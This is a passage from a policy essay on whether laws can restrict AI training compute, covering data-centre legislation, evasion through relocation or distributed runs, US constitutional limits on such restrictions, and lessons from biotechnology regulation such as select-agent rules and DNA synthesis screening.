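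A lot of compute sits in a few places. Cottier and Bye's comparison with Horinger implies that Colossus 2 in Tennessee has more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is equal to about 7% of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026, although the world total has grown a good deal since. Ownership is even more concentrated, so inspectors could cover most of the world's AI compute by dealing with five companies, though they would have to visit many buildings.

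Inspectors would need the operator's records, or some way of monitoring the data centre's computers, to find out whether they were being used to train a model or answer users' questions.

### Laws on construction, power and prices

Most American laws and bills on data centres were written for purposes other than slowing AI. The main exception is the bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Bill to Ban Data Centers* reports that it would halt construction of new data centres nationwide until Congress sets up a framework for regulating AI.

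Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so an American freeze on data centre construction would have a large effect at first. But existing data centres would continue to train models. If the freeze covered only construction, their owners could also replace old chips with faster ones, and companies could build abroad. The bill's limits on related exports are presumably meant to make building abroad harder.

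Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, would require yearly environmental reports from any AI facility, or connected group of facilities, with a peak load or capacity above 50 megawatts. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports, except for confidential business information, and could fine operators whose reports were more than six months late. A 2024 version left reporting voluntary.

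Fifty megawatts can power at most 40,000 H100s, which would take about 14 months to match Grok 4's training compute, though newer chips would take less time because they do more with the same power. The threshold would therefore cover practically any site where a company could quickly train a frontier model. The reports would give the government a list of these sites without revealing what their owners were training.

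The Ratepayer Protection Act would direct state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. The House passed it by 417 votes to 3 in September 2026, but Senate Democrats blocked it. Broadband Breakfast also reports that California's governor signed seven data-centre bills that month, three of which move grid costs from households to operators. Local governments can delay or prevent construction through their control of land use.

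| Measure | What it acts on | Threshold | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Construction, in order to slow AI | New data centres | Introduced in March |
| Environmental Impacts Act | Information about power, water and other effects | 50 megawatts | Introduced in June |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Who pays for grid upgrades | 100 megawatts | Passed the House, blocked in the Senate |
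| Three of California's seven laws | Who pays for grid upgrades | Varies by law | Signed in September |
| Remote-access rule | Chips used for restricted foreign customers | About 750 H100s | In force |

These measures are good evidence that governments can find large data centres and impose duties on them, but much weaker evidence that governments can control what happens inside. A company that pays for its own substation can still train any model it likes. Malaysia has come closer to regulating compute directly. According to The Vanguard USA, its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports as well as their power use.

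### Moving abroad, owning the machines and splitting the work

The growth of South-East Asian data centres shows how easily computing can move when a restriction applies in only some countries. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on many governments adopting it, since developers could otherwise move to places with less oversight. American cloud companies also fear losing foreign customers to competitors that face fewer rules.

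The remote-access rule partly addresses this by applying to American chips anywhere in the world. It also requires a licence to send them to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts recipients with American headquarters or parent companies as long as the supplier files monthly reports. An American developer that wanted to escape a ban at home could therefore build in Malaysia under the present rules. A government that wanted to restrict development would have to remove that exemption, and it would still have no control over a site filled with Huawei chips.

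A developer with its own cluster has no independent cloud provider to check its identity or cut it off. This matters less for large companies, because their sites are conspicuous and the government already knows who they are. It is harder to know whether their records are accurate. An inspector could compare them with the site's electricity use and the number of chips its suppliers delivered, though neither would show which model the chips had trained.

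Splitting a training run between many sites would hide it better. At 750 H100s per site, just within the limit of the remote-access rule, the 100-day run would need about 227 sites drawing roughly a megawatt each. No building would stand out, and if the developer rented from many providers, none would see the whole run. The rule counts linked sites together, and the environmental bill does much the same for a "connected group", but governments would need a way to combine providers' records to find the links. The developer would also face the communication problems of any scattered run.

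Combining records would also make the privacy problem worse. Companies keep their training methods secret for commercial reasons, and many cloud customers store medical or personal data. Heim and colleagues would limit providers mostly to information they already have for billing and operations, and to very large workloads. That protects ordinary customers better than the 2024 proposal, which covered everyone who opened an account. The protection would weaken if the government lowered the size threshold as training became more efficient, because more customers' workloads would exceed it.

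### Three hundred chips in an ordinary building

Suppose a university or start-up buys 300 H100s and puts them in its office basement. At the earlier estimate of about $30,000 each, they cost $9 million. They draw about 375 kilowatts before cooling, less than a hundredth of the threshold in the environmental bill. The building might need a better electricity connection and extra cooling on the roof, but these changes wouldn't attract attention in a satellite picture.

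In a year the chips could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. They would need about 18 months to match the training compute of gpt-oss-120B and 155 years to match Grok 4's. The owner therefore could not compete with the frontier companies, but could break a ban set at 10²⁴ operations in less than four months.

If a start-up rented its chips, the cloud provider would know its name and how much compute it had used, and could stop the run. A law could require providers to check any customer renting more than a few hundred chips, but they would then have to check many more universities and small companies. A start-up that bought its chips would avoid these controls. The best remaining records would be the seller's, since an order for 300 data-centre chips is unusual enough to report. Those records would identify the buyer but not show what the chips were being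 used for.

This case also gets harder with time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, then in about four and a half years, a year's work on these 300 chips would be enough to match today's Grok 4. If they cut it sixfold a year, that point would come in less than three years.

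## What legislatures have the power to forbid

The claim that the law can't stop the start-up with 300 chips in its basement from training a large model could mean that the legislature has no power to forbid the training, or that officials have no means of finding out about it. Premise 4 is about the second. A legislature can have power over things its officials rarely see, such as what people grow at home, and lack power over things in plain view, such as a newspaper article.

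In the United States, Congress very probably has the power to restrict large training runs, wherever they take place. Existing statutes give the president only part of that power, and the Constitution limits how the government can write and enforce the rules.

### Home-grown cannabis and home-trained models

Congress can legislate only under the powers listed in the Constitution. The most useful one here is the power to regulate commerce among the states, and *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) shows how far into a home it reaches. Diane Monson grew six cannabis plants at home for her own medical use, which California allowed. Federal agents destroyed them. Monson and another patient, Angel Raich, argued that cannabis nobody sold or took out of the state had nothing to do with interstate commerce.

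The Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to three. It held that Congress could reasonably believe that home growing, added up across the country, would affect the national cannabis market, partly because some of the crop would end up there. The Court had reasoned the same way in 1942 about a farmer who grew wheat for use on his own farm.

This reasoning fits a home-trained model at least as well as Monson's plants, because the model's owner can send the weights to every state within minutes. The best counter-argument relies on *Lopez* (1995) and *Morrison* (2000), in which the Court struck down federal laws on guns near schools and on violence against women because the conduct was not economic. A hobbyist could argue that training models for fun is not economic either, but Monson lost even though she sold nothing. Courts have not yet applied *Raich* to computing, but it is fairly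 safe to predict that they would.

### What a president can do without Congress

Presidents have based AI measures on three existing statutes, each of which covers only part of the field.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the basis for the chip controls. It covers exports, transfers between foreign parties and some help that Americans give to foreign projects, but not sales by American shops to American customers. It also exempts the Commerce Department from the usual rule-making procedure. The department could therefore issue its rule on rented computing on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later.

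The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers relied on it. The act does not cover a purely American training run, and it exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020 a federal court relied partly on that exemption when it suspended a ban on TikTok, and a publisher of model weights would probably claim the same exemption.

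The Defense Production Act of 1950 was the basis for the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110. According to Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, the act's main powers let a president put government orders ahead of private contracts, prohibit the hoarding of scarce materials and demand information from companies. On a generous reading, these powers might cover compulsory reports on training runs, or an order that cloud providers serve approved customers first. But Congress wrote the act to secure supplies for defence, and Mark and Scher doubt that a president could use it to stop anyone from releasing a model. Nobody challenged the order in court before President Trump rescinded it, so its legal basis remains untested.

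A more ambitious order would run into the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency needed clear authority from Congress to make power companies shift from coal to other sources, because requiring that shift was so important to the economy. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their statutes. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing system for AI models needs a new act of Congress.

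Such an act would also have to deal with delay. Mark and Scher describe the ordinary procedure for an important rule as up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and up to 90 more days of review. These steps can take eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, it would roughly halve over those eight months. Congress can waive most of these steps, as it did for export controls.

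Scher works at MIRI, which favours restriction. MIRI describes Mark and Scher's paper as a mentored project outside its team's expertise and as a starting point for further work.

### From publishing code to running it

The best-known constitutional objection is that code is speech, which the First Amendment protects. This argument comes from three appeals court cases about people who wanted to publish programs.

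Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student, and the government required a licence before he could publish it. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, reasoning that programmers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas. The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, as Lu (2025) points out in *Compute Monitoring*, but people often quote the ruling as settled law.

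In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a way of exchanging ideas about programming, but added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but still upheld an order against posting it online, because the law targeted what the program did.

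None of these people wanted permission to run a program. A training run is weeks of arithmetic on a cluster, and it communicates nothing to anyone. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, which are instructions to a machine. They also think the First Amendment doesn't cover hardware at all. *Vartuli* (2000), another Second Circuit case, supports the distinction between algorithms and weights. The court upheld a federal registration requirement for the sellers of a trading program because customers were meant to follow the program's signals mechanically.

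An opponent of restriction could reply that governments can suppress speech by limiting what people need to produce it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that only a few large newspapers had to pay. Compute may be to AI what ink is to newspapers, and a high compute threshold also applies to only a few companies. This argument is stronger if a model's answers are protected speech. Peter Salib argues that they are not, while Eugene Volokh stresses that the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information. Mark and Scher think courts will protect the output as the speech of the person using the model.

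The likely answer to the argument from Minnesota's ink tax is that the tax singled out the press, while a limit on the number of operations used in training applies equally to a chatbot, a weather model and a program that designs proteins. Courts usually uphold a rule that burdens speech only incidentally if it serves an important purpose and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. A limit based only on the size of the training run would probably pass that test. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or the training of a model counts as speech.

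A licence is more open to legal challenge if it depends on a model's output. Courts treat a requirement to get permission before speaking as a prior restraint, and allow it only if there are clear standards, a quick decision, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Mark and Scher think a licensing system could meet these conditions. But safety tests evaluate a model's text, so a court might decide that they regulate content. The government would then have to show that the tests were narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The best precedent Mark and Scher cite is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid even training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups. They think a court would accept this comparison more readily for help with biological weapons than for the loss of control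 over an AI system.

Restricting the research itself, which Barnett suggested as a supplement to compute caps, would face the hardest legal test. To stop a publication, the government has to show that it would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. Mark and Scher warn that the case only weakly supports secrecy based on AI dangers that have not yet been demonstrated.

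### Heat, electricity and customer records

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), a leading case, an agent suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis under lamps at his home in Oregon. The agent pointed a thermal camera at the house from the street and found the garage unusually warm. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this was a search, and that police need a warrant before they use a device that is not in general public use to learn what is happening inside a home.

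Officials therefore can't scan a neighbourhood with heat cameras to find home clusters. They would learn little anyway, since a top gaming card gives off about as much heat as a small electric heater, whether its owner is training a model or playing a game. They could still get a warrant with other evidence, such as a large order of cards.

Industrial sites have less protection. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed the government to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant. The ruling supports using satellite pictures to count the cooling units on a data centre.

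Records of electricity use have some Fourth Amendment protection. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that protection for information they hand to a company, such as the telephone numbers they dial. But in 2018 the Seventh Circuit decided that a city's collection of household electricity readings every 15 minutes was a search, because the readings revealed enough about life at home. The court allowed the collection because its purpose wasn't to prosecute anyone. A programme that examined every household's readings for signs of AI training would be harder to defend.

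Lu applies the same doctrine to cloud providers. She expects courts to protect encrypted data but not the facts that a provider records for its own business, such as how much compute a customer bought. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for phone-location records even though a telephone company held them, and Lu infers that courts will be wary of treating everything in the cloud as disclosed. But the legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption can't create a right to privacy, because scrambling a message is like writing it in a foreign language. Courts haven't settled the question for cloud data.

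A reporting duty can also raise a free-speech problem, because the First Amendment limits what the government can make people say. Courts are lenient about required disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. Lu thinks a duty to report that a customer used a certain amount of compute would survive a First Amendment challenge. She is less confident about the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to make providers judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks, because that calls for an opinion. She thinks an order to build a way around customers' encryption would probably not survive.

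Apple raised that last issue in 2016 when the FBI demanded help unlocking a dead gunman's iPhone. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, recall that the FBI hired someone else to break into the phone before a court could decide. They expect companies to resist monitoring built into chips for similar reasons, even if it collects nothing private.

Legislatures also can't always force individuals who have broken a ban to report themselves. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't punish a man for failing to register an illegal gun, since registering it would have meant incriminating himself. Somebody training an illegal model at home could use the same defence against a duty to report it, but companies have no privilege against self-incrimination.

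### Paying for banned chips

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this to raisins that farmers had to hand over to a government programme. If the government took the start-up's 300 chips for its own use, it would probably owe the start-up the chips' market value, about $9 million at the prices assumed earlier.

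Owners have a weaker claim when the government restricts what they can do with their property than when it takes the property. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, even feathers that people already owned. Maryland went further and banned possession of devices that make guns fire faster, and the Fourth Circuit ruled in 2020 that the state owed the owners nothing. A ban on holding more than eight H100s might survive on the same reasoning, especially if owners had time to sell the surplus to licensed buyers. If the owners won, the usual remedy would be compensation, so a government willing to pay could keep the ban.

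### Montana's right to compute

Some states have considered limiting their own power to restrict computing. Montana limited its power when Governor Greg Gianforte signed Senate Bill 212 on 16 April 2025 (Montana Free Press, *2025 Capitol Tracker*, 2025). The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which argues for such laws, calls Montana the first jurisdiction in the world to enact a right to compute.

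Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-204. Right to compute* (2025) allows the government to restrict people's ability to "privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes" only when the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The code's *2-10-203. Definitions* (2025) defines that interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means can't achieve.

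Montana law sets a test for restrictions on computing that is close to the strictest American courts apply, and it covers hardware, which the First Amendment probably doesn't. If the state limited each person to eight H100 chips, it would need evidence of the danger and would have to explain why a reporting duty wouldn't be enough. An earlier draft of the law accepted only interests in public health or safety. Legislators dropped those words, which gives the state slightly more room to justify a restriction.

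The phrase "for lawful purposes" may limit the act's protection. A state lawyer could argue that once the legislature bans training above a certain size, such training is no longer lawful and so no longer protected. A court might well reject that argument, since it would exempt any restriction from the act's test.

Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is also an ordinary statute, which a later legislature can repeal or override. In it, the legislature finds that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression already include a right to own and use computers. If Montana's courts agreed, that right would survive the act's repeal, but a legislature's findings don't bind the courts.

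The idea has spread to other states, at least as a proposal. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has published a version. In New Hampshire, Representative Keith Ammon proposed putting a right to compute in the state constitution.

Federal law overrides state law, so none of these measures could block a federal restriction, but they could make one harder to enforce. Under *Printz v. United States* (1997), Congress can't order state officials to carry out a federal programme, so Montana could leave all the inspections to federal agents. Since *Raich*, many states have similarly left enforcement of the federal cannabis ban largely to federal agents.

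### Washington and the states

The federal government could also take away the states' power to regulate AI development, which is called pre-emption. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that does this. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump has tried other ways to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over these laws and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House published proposals for Congress under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports. The proposals would still let local authorities decide where companies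 put data centres. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a draft statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to override state AI laws. No court has ruled on the question in the main test case. xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's AI law, but the state replaced it with a weaker one before a judgment (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

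In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill that would, for three years, override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). States could still regulate how people use AI. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft would turn the California, New York and Illinois safety laws into federal rules. If enacted, the bill would very likely void a state ban on large training runs.

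Obernolte and Trahan's later FRONTIER Act is narrower. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would bar states from imposing new duties only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would let stricter state laws stand. Obernolte has not endorsed the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, which makes a sweeping ban on state AI laws less likely. Trump could still veto a bill that protected those laws.

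### Europe and China

The European Union can act only where its treaties give it power. The AI Act rests mainly on the power to harmonise rules for the common market, and it largely does not cover research and development before a model reaches that market. The EU's top court annulled a ban on tobacco advertising in 2000 because it did too little to help trade between member states, but later upheld a ban on selling oral tobacco. The EU could therefore probably ban the sale of certain chips or models, but it would have more trouble justifying a ban on private training that never leads to a product. National parliaments have wider powers and could pass such a ban, provided that it limited property and free expression no more than necessary.

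China's legislature faces no comparable obstacle, since Chinese courts can't strike down a statute as unconstitutional. In 2021 the government banned one kind of large computation, cryptocurrency mining, but it had trouble enforcing the ban. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell to zero that July and was back above a fifth by September, apparently because miners had gone underground.

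### Which restrictions are most exposed

The table ranks four American restrictions from least to most vulnerable to legal challenge. The order is a judgement, since courts have ruled on the principles involved but not on these restrictions as applied to AI.

| Restriction | Legal basis | Main challenge | If the challenge succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on sales | Existing law for exports, a new act for sales at home | The statute doesn't cover the transaction, such as renting | The government loses part of the rule |
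| Duty to report | Existing state laws, preferably a new act for a federal duty | It demands opinions or customers' private data | The government has to ask for less |
| Licence to train | A new act | It is a prior restraint, or the agency exceeds its authority | A court may block the whole system |
| Ban on possession | A new act | It takes property, leads to unlawful searches and burdens ordinary uses of computers | The government pays owners, loses evidence or loses the ban |

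The legal position of the last two depends on where the legislature draws the line. A ban on owning gaming cards would affect millions of people who use them for films, games and other expression, and a court could easily find it far broader than necessary. A limit of eight H100s would affect very few people, and might be safer in court than a licence that depended on a model's output.

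## How biotechnology law has and has not reached private work

Premise 5 is that a restriction isn't worth having if it misses private work. Biotechnology is a good test of this because its tools have also become cheap (sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 about twenty years later) and governments have regulated it for half a century. Most American rules come with public funding and don't cover purely private laboratories. Other rules apply to anyone who works in a particular city, keeps a particular germ or sells a particular product. Some private work has escaped nearly all of these rules, yet governments have kept most of them and are still adding more. Governments evidently think partial rules are worthwhile, though they could be wrong.

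### Rules that come with public money

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some of them feared it might create new diseases. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues to postpone the most worrying experiments. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to agree on how to resume. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, drew on their conclusions for its Guidelines of June 1976, which set a level of containment for each kind of experiment and banned a few kinds.

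A university that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to apply the Guidelines to all such research, including projects that companies paid for, or risk losing its grants. A company that took no NIH money could ignore them. Congress debated several bills to bind companies in 1977 and 1978 but passed none, so NIH offered to review plans that companies submitted voluntarily. Leading firms said they followed the Guidelines, but NIH had no power to check.

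No known epidemic came out of a recombinant DNA laboratory in those years. This is weak evidence that the Guidelines worked, because most of the experiments turned out to be safer than people had feared, and NIH soon relaxed the rules.

American policy still draws the line in nearly the same place. President Trump's Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (May 2025), set out to restrict "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a germ more dangerous, for instance by making it spread more easily or resist treatment. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funds, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Officials had 180 days to produce it. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington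 Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, which argues for tighter control, says the deadline of 1 November 2025 passed without a strategy.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) followed in July 2026 and bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the country would take "additional statutory action", and a group of agencies will explore the options for privately funded work. Laboratories that take no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent checks, and may find it harder to get federal funds later if they don't. As of December 2026, nineteen months after it was issued, the order has produced only this encouragement for those laboratories.

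The policy reaches some private work indirectly. An institution that takes federal money for life sciences has to look for dangerous research among all its projects, whoever pays for them, and report what it finds to its main funding agency every year. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* adds that a false certification could lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. The government would therefore hear about a risky experiment that a company paid for at a university, but not if the company ran the same experiment in its own building.

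### One city's ordinance

Harvard University's plan for a new high-containment laboratory alarmed the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976. The city council asked for a halt to the riskier kinds of recombinant DNA research and appointed a panel of residents, most of them not scientists, to study the matter. In February 1977 it passed an ordinance that applied the NIH Guidelines, with some additions, to everyone in the city, whether NIH, a company or the researcher paid for the work.

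The city council had thus regulated private research when Congress would not. In 1981 it added a permit requirement, as companies were becoming interested in Cambridge. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology firms, opened laboratories there soon afterwards, and the city became one of the world's largest centres of the industry. The ordinance clearly didn't drive private research away, and may have attracted some by giving companies settled rules while other towns were still arguing. But it applied only within the city limits, so anyone who disliked it could work in a town without such rules.

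### Listed pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist in Ohio with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial collection, using the letterhead of a laboratory that didn't exist. Prosecutors could charge him only with fraud, because no federal law stopped a private person from owning plague. In 1996 Congress responded by requiring the government to regulate transfers of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. In 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, Congress extended the rules to possession.

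Select-agent rules apply to anyone in the United States, with or without public funding. A laboratory that wants to keep one of about 60 listed agents must register, let inspectors in and submit its staff to FBI background checks. Unregistered possession can bring up to five years in prison. Fewer than 300 organisations have registered, so inspectors can visit them all. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists these rules alongside several that bind only federally funded researchers. The July 2026 policy left the select-agent rules in force.

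The rules don't cover a germ that isn't on the list, however dangerous someone makes it. They also depend on registered people being trustworthy. The FBI concluded that the anthrax in the letters came from a government scientist who was authorized to work with it, but he died before any trial.

### The companies that make DNA

Biologists no longer need to possess an organism to work with its genes, because they can order custom-made DNA online. Many laboratories depend on a much smaller number of suppliers, so the suppliers are a point of control. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how a company screens orders, from the viewpoint of a DNA company executive. The company compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

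For years American suppliers screened orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts that the government published guidance in 2010 and the industry turned it into standards. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which also set the first compute threshold for AI, then led to binding conditions. Under ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, researchers with federal life-science funding could buy only from suppliers that screened. President Trump's order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace that framework, and for more than a year it was unclear what would follow.

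The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, sets out what a supplier has to do to sell to federally funded researchers:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, has verified;
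- check who its customers are;
- report suspicious orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. New ones will have to refuse any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use. The federal agency will test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. These requirements take full effect in October 2027.

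Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may find it simpler to screen everyone, but nothing requires them to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Gammack calls the voluntary system "largely an honor system" in which the company that skips the checks may win the order.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of coverage in the magazine *Science*, reports that several biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but criticised its gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks a malicious buyer could get round the minimum length by splitting an order. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy doesn't cover synthesizers that laboratories already own. Manufacturers may offer to buy these machines back but don't have to.

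Congress could close the largest gap. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes S. 3741, a bill that would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill and pass the result early in 2027. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA companies in signing an open letter in June 2026 that asked for such a law. A screening law would guard against one danger of freely copied AI models without restricting the models.

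Europe has no binding screening duty yet. Britain published guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to screen, but no British statute appears to require it. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would impose screening duties. Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* reported in June 2026 that full negotiations on the main text had not begun, so the act is very unlikely to bind anyone in December 2026.

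| | Rule on screening DNA orders, December 2026 | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy, in full force from October 2027 | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers that want their business |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance | Nobody |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | Nobody until it passes and takes effect |

American rules may still influence foreign suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that companies abroad could adopt screening to keep access to American customers, which would spread the practice without a treaty. The rule on remote access to American chips depends on similar economic pressure.

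Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) give the clearest answer to premise 5 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on screening. By 2030, they want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want enough secrecy that a would-be attacker can't easily tell which companies would let an order through. So they regard a restriction with known gaps as a success if the gaps are hard to find. They admit that new laboratory methods and AI agents have already made some screening inadequate, and say they would drop the approach if it stopped working.

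### Licences and approval before sale

German law regulates genetic engineering itself, rather than its funding, the germs used or their suppliers. In 1989 a court in Hesse ruled that the chemical company Hoechst could not run a plant that made insulin with engineered bacteria, because parliament had never passed a law permitting such plants. Parliament passed the Genetic Engineering Act the next year. Anyone who genetically modifies an organism must do so in a laboratory that the authorities know about. The operator only has to notify them of work in the lowest risk class, but needs a permit for work in the two highest.

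The act also covers amateurs. In 2017, when an American company was selling gene-editing kits to hobbyists, Germany's consumer protection office warned that using one outside a registered laboratory could bring a fine of up to €50,000, and that releasing a modified organism could mean up to three years in prison. But inspectors visit registered laboratories, so someone who uses a kit at home without telling anyone will probably get away with it. The licence mainly restrains those with something to lose, such as companies and universities.

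Hoechst didn't start producing insulin at the plant until 1998, about fifteen years after American patients could first buy insulin from engineered bacteria. Opponents of AI licensing could fairly cite this as a warning about delay.

Rules requiring approval before sale also apply to everyone, but they cover only products offered for sale. American regulators must approve a new medicine whether its developer is a university or a private firm. In 2017 they declared the sale of do-it-yourself gene therapy kits illegal, but did not stop people from experimenting on themselves. In the EU, a company needs consent to market certain modified micro-organisms. The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul* reports that member states want to limit the first consent to ten years and offer some products a faster procedure. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants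 to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) announces rules that make it easier to sell plants bred with newer methods. Legislators relaxed these controls because they judged some products safe or useful, not because they had found the controls impossible to enforce.

### Horsepox, edited embryos and a warehouse in Reedley

In 2016 a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta, in Canada, used commercially bought DNA to re-create horsepox, a virus related to smallpox and thought to be extinct. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company that wanted to develop a vaccine, funded the work. Little law applied to it. American policy on risky research covered federally funded work with 15 listed agents, and horsepox wasn't one of them. The team did consult Canadian regulators, but they may not have understood the project's significance, according to a report to the World Health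 Organization's smallpox committee. No rule required anyone to decide whether the benefits justified showing that the virus could be re-created.

The same gap would exist today in the United States. The July 2026 policy counts re-creating an extinct germ as a dangerous result, but a company that takes no federal money could still re-create one in its own laboratory.

He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited. Chinese rules from 2003 prohibited this but set no specific criminal penalty, and nobody enforced them in time to prevent the births. Investigators found that he had raised the money himself and forged an ethics approval. A court convicted him in December 2019 of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China then made implanting edited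 embryos a crime in itself.

Three children had already been born by the time of the punishment, but it may have deterred other scientists. Nobody announced another such birth between 2019 and 2025, though a scientist who feared prison would have good reason not to announce one.

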